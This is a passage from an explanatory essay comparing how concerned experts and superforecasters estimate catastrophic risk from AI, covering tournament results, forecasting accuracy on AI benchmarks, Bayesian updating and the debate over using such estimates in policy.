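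An experiment could distinguish fairly well between people learning from their peers and conforming to them. Researchers could show all participants the evidence that changed a respected colleague's mind, but tell only a random half that the colleague had changed it. If people respond to their peers only for the information, being told about the colleague should have little further effect. If it still has a large effect, especially on answers given in public, conformity is a better explanation. Some effect could remain even among sensible people, because a trusted colleague's judgment also helps them decide how strong the evidence is.

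Even sensible trust can produce a cascade. The five researchers on the list know one another's work, so one might lower an estimate because another had. If their errors correlated at 0.6, three of them would count as only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4, independent opinions. A participant who treated changes by three of them as three separate discoveries would overreact, and anyone who followed that participant would add to the mistake.

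### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The median estimates were much closer:

| Period in which a bad outcome first occurs | Concerned | Sceptical |
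|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because each is a median, and medians need not add up.

The longer horizon explains only part of this agreement. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptical group's. For the wider set of outcomes, which includes disasters that leave many survivors, it was less than five times as high by the same date. Extending the period to a thousand years brought the two medians within ten percentage points of each other.

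Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics expected that a long list of important tasks would remain for people, that robotics would progress slowly, or that people would choose not to use the technology widely.

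The agreement is easy to overstate. Nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and the estimates of 30% and 40% may partly reflect the same feeling that almost anything could happen in that time. Listing several disasters can also raise estimates by making each one easier to imagine, as support theory predicts. Still, the answers suggest that the sceptics do not think AI is harmless. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

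### Worldview, personality and selection

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from views of the world that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many animals that died out after a more intelligent species arrived. Eight weeks of argument about AI gave neither side a strong reason to give up its reference class. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

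The 2022 tournament gives some support to this explanation, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. A general belief that civilisation is fragile would produce that pattern, but so would a habit of writing 1% for anything that seems very unlikely, where another person would write 0.01%. The correlation therefore can't all count as evidence of a worldview.

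The evidence on personality is much weaker. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which could mean that they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. But the organisers had picked the sceptics from people who had written good explanations in a long tournament, which would favour conscientious people regardless of their views on AI, and they had not selected the concerned participants in the same way. A reader of the tournament announcement suggested giving everyone a standard personality test and adding a group of university researchers who work on unrelated subjects. That would show whether these traits are linked to people's estimates or to joining a forecasting project.

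Selection probably explains more of the stalemate than personality does. Most of the concerned participants had worked on AI or its risks, and all the sceptics had spent months in a tournament that covered AI risk. Anyone easily persuaded by the usual arguments had already had plenty of time to change sides, and would then no longer have qualified for the same group, so the 22 who remained were unusually hard to move. At Soares's Harvard lecture, by contrast, newcomers to the subject moved much further in one evening than people who knew it well.

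These explanations can all be partly true. A worldview may lead someone into a community, and the community may then strengthen it. To separate the explanations, researchers could recruit people with no settled view of AI risk, measure their beliefs about other dangers, and randomly assign them to discuss AI with a concerned group, a sceptical group or a mixed one. If most participants moved towards the view of whichever group they joined, the opinions of long-standing members would deserve less weight as independent evidence. If participants moved in the same direction in every group, the arguments would be the more likely cause.

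## Whether concerned forecasters are more or less accurate

The concerned and sceptical groups still disagreed after debating, so an outsider might compare their forecasting records to decide which group to trust. If people who fear AI forecast other events more accurately, their high risk estimates would deserve extra weight. Several studies now allow this comparison, but they mostly cover forecasts of one to three years, while the disputed estimates run to 2100.

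### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known outcomes. They covered AI, green technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the domain experts. They gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

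| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

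Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose scores were typical of the bottom 3% of participants.

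But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

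Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. This makes a strong link between worry and accuracy unlikely, but a weak one could still exist, because luck affects scores when there are so few questions. For example, if skill and worry had a true correlation of 0.3, and lasting skill accounted for 40% of the variation in scores, the observed correlation would be only about 0.19 (0.3 × √0.4).

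### Experts who expected more change

The results in both fields are consistent with the experts simply expecting more change than the superforecasters did, which helped them on AI and hurt them on green technology. Suppose Anna gives each of ten inventions a 70% chance of succeeding within three years, and Ben gives each a 30% chance. If five succeed, both have a Brier score of 0.29. But someone who looked only at the five successes would think Anna was a much better forecaster.

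It is reasonable to give the AI questions more weight than the price of hydrogen, since the dispute is about AI and knowledge of one technology may not help with another. But because of self-selection, specialists may tend to expect their own field to advance quickly. AI experts with this tendency would have given higher probabilities than the superforecasters whether or not they had special insight. The climate questions show how forecasts with the same tendency turn out in a field that moved slowly. The climate and AI experts were presumably mostly different people, though, so the climate errors don't show that anyone reasoned badly about AI.

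Experts haven't always predicted AI progress more accurately either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, began in 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They underestimated progress, as did forecasters in a follow-up for 2023. According to Steinhardt, experts underestimated it even more. The tournament's AI experts may have done better than the superforecasters because they were a different sort of expert, because the questions were different, or by luck.

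### From test scores to catastrophe

On average, the domain experts gave the four AI results a probability of 24.6%, about 2.5 times the superforecasters' 9.7%. This is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable two views made the same evidence. A reader who initially trusted the two groups equally could use it to raise the probability that the experts are the better guide from 50% to about 71% (2.5 / 3.5).

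It would be a mistake to multiply the risk of extinction by 2.5 as well. The median AI expert put that risk at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, so a reader who trusts them equally has an average of 1.7%. With 71% of the weight on the experts, the average is

0.71 × 3% + 0.29 × 0.38% ≈ 2.2%

which is only about a third higher. One could get a more dramatic result by multiplying the ratios for the four questions, which gives about 65 and puts nearly all the weight on the experts. But that would treat the four results as independent, when much of each depended on how quickly language models improved.

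Even the rise to 2.2% assumes that whoever was right about test scores is more likely, to the same degree, to be right about extinction. The risk has at least two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe | advanced AI)

High test scores mainly raise the estimated chance that highly capable AI will be developed. But both groups in the eight-week project already gave about a 90% chance to AI that outperforms people in nearly all fields by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase their risk estimates by only about a tenth.

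The groups disagree far more about the second part, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is weak evidence about it. An AI that people can control is about as likely to win one as an AI that they can't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Test scores can still change estimates of the risk by showing that AI will arrive sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. The size of the change depends on how much more dangerous fast progress is than slow progress.

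### A year of forecasts from worried people

The AI Digest, a publication about AI, asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. They were much more worried than AI researchers in general. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030.

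| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
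| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The two later starting values come from o3, an OpenAI model whose results appeared around the time of the survey.

The worried forecasters did well on two of the five tests, were moderately wrong on two, and greatly underestimated AI's hacking ability. Among those whose reasons Epoch AI reviewed, many had expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, and some had not extended the existing trend. The worried forecasters overestimated AI's performance on SWE-bench Verified, as *AI 2027* did.

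Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting value. The companies' combined annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Applying the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast to that figure gives about $22 billion. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold, which hardly anyone seems to have expected.

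The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigned to its own models. Their median forecasts of a rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and all three levels rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge skill, and OpenAI decided the outcomes, but the largest error was the 30% forecast, which underestimated a danger.

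The forecasters' errors went in both directions, so their worry didn't make them consistently exaggerate AI's abilities. One of their worst errors was underestimating AI's commercial success. They did overestimate how worried other people would become, as did the strongest believers in AI risk in the 2022 tournament.

The AI Digest survey can't show whether concerned people forecast better than sceptical ones, because it had no comparable sceptical group. The nearest comparison is between respondents who expected machines that outdo people at every task by 2030 and those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the small advantage for those who expected them later wasn't statistically significant. Comparing the survey's results with those of the 2022 tournament wouldn't be fair, because the survey's respondents were forecasting only a year ahead and could already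 see how fast language models were improving.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun a larger and more regular test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the early forecasts fell far short of the predictions of the heads of AI companies. Experts also disagreed widely. Disagreement between them accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

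The first results suggest that the panel is again underestimating AI. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on such tests. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast was still much too low, but the gain that experts expected to take five years amounted to only a few problems.

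Something similar happened with METR's time horizons. In a survey in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected the longest horizon at an 80% success rate to rise from an hour and a half to about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that both groups raised their expectations. On a ten-point scale of AI's effect on society by 2040, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who had answered nine months earlier, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The superforecasters now expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, two years before the experts did. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives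 before 2100, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. The superforecasters' answers to these questions no longer fit the reputation for expecting slow progress that the 2022 tournament may have given them.

Superforecasters also take some dangers from AI more seriously than the experts do. In the survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. Experts also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years:

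| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These medians show roughly how much evidence of faster progress should matter to someone who accepts them. Suppose a reader gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, ignoring anything in between. The risk by 2100 is then 3.6%. Test results that are 2.5 times as likely under rapid progress raise its probability to about 38%, which raises the risk to

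0.38 × 10% + 0.62 × 2% ≈ 5%

The evidence raises the estimated risk by a factor of about 1.4. A sceptic who thinks catastrophe very unlikely in either case would change their estimate even less in absolute terms.

The panel's experts seem less worried than those in the 2022 tournament. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe with the same death toll by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, so the difference may come largely from who took part.

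An early LEAP result also shows how a forecast can be reported as a different claim. LEAP asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) pointed out that the report presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. A panelist who was certain of moderate progress, but thought a quarter of the others would call it rapid, would have answered 25% for rapid progress while believing it had no chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

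### How far forecasting skill extends

Most people accept a forecaster's record as evidence only about similar questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay on AI as Normal Technology that existential risk estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They imagine an excellent election forecaster who predicts that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections gives us no reason to believe that prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is just as unlike anything forecasters have been right about.

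The evidence on time horizons supports some of this caution. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a 2015 finding by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Even 300 days is far short of the roughly 28,000 days between the tournament and the year 2100. Accuracy also varies by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

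Across the 38 outcomes now known, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, with the experts ahead on AI. This undercuts one argument by Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2024 that anyone using the tournament's risk estimates should give more weight to the superforecasters', because past research had found that domain experts forecast worse. Preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% therefore requires a different argument.

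They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of a range. But choosing a higher number isn't always an error. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, they should estimate about 5%, even though that looks close to the top of the range.

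### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to using these estimates in policy is that a government in a liberal democracy owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom. They argue that one person's guess isn't a good enough reason to stop a company from releasing an AI model openly. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. For AI, they have no such count and no tested theory, so a forecaster can offer only personal judgment.

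Narayanan and Kapoor add that officials may misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Turning a vague fear into a number achieves little if officials then turn the number back into a vague impression. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of narrower events, such as economic effects or test scores, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them.

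Even those need careful definitions. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released.

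Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they argue that the probabilities given for AI risk have too little support. Some critics attack a position they don't hold. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), for example, Doom Debates accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, thinks probabilities let others see who has been right about AI progress and can complement scenarios and qualitative predictions in policy debates. This is a good argument for stating beliefs as numbers, but it works much better for forecasts of the next few years than for forecasts of extinction, which nobody will be able to score.

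A stronger reply is that doubt about the estimates isn't a reason for inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked whether policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. He also noted that if forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. But someone who builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, so it isn't clear that the burden should fall only on those who want restrictions.

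Englander also argues, in an exchange that Marcus published, that a risk estimate matters only in relation to a particular decision. In a simple version, a precaution is worth its cost if

risk × share of the risk it removes × loss > cost

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts, and three invented precautions show when the difference matters:

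| Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the risk exceeds | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| $3 trillion | 50% | 6% | No | Yes |
| $10 trillion | 50% | 20% | No | No |

A government could adopt the cheapest measure and reject the most expensive one without deciding which group to believe. It would only need a reason to think that the risk is above 0.1% and below 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that nobody has justified those limits, and that a large enough loss makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. They compare the second problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. The objection is strongest when the estimated loss includes all the people who might ever live, and weaker when a measure is cheap and would also prevent smaller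 accidents.

The calculation also depends on what the precaution would change, which a single risk estimate doesn't show. Another reader of the essay gave the example of asteroids. If people would certainly deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. Likewise, a forecaster who estimates a low risk from AI may be assuming that governments will act. Officials would learn more from two estimates, one with the policy and one without it.

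Forecasters may find conditional questions harder. AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that the systems of the time did significantly worse when a question began with "if". The institute is preparing a new test, but even a good result would leave another problem. Governments may be most likely to restrict AI when it already looks most dangerous, so a forecaster could correctly expect more disasters in years with restrictions, even if the restrictions prevent some.
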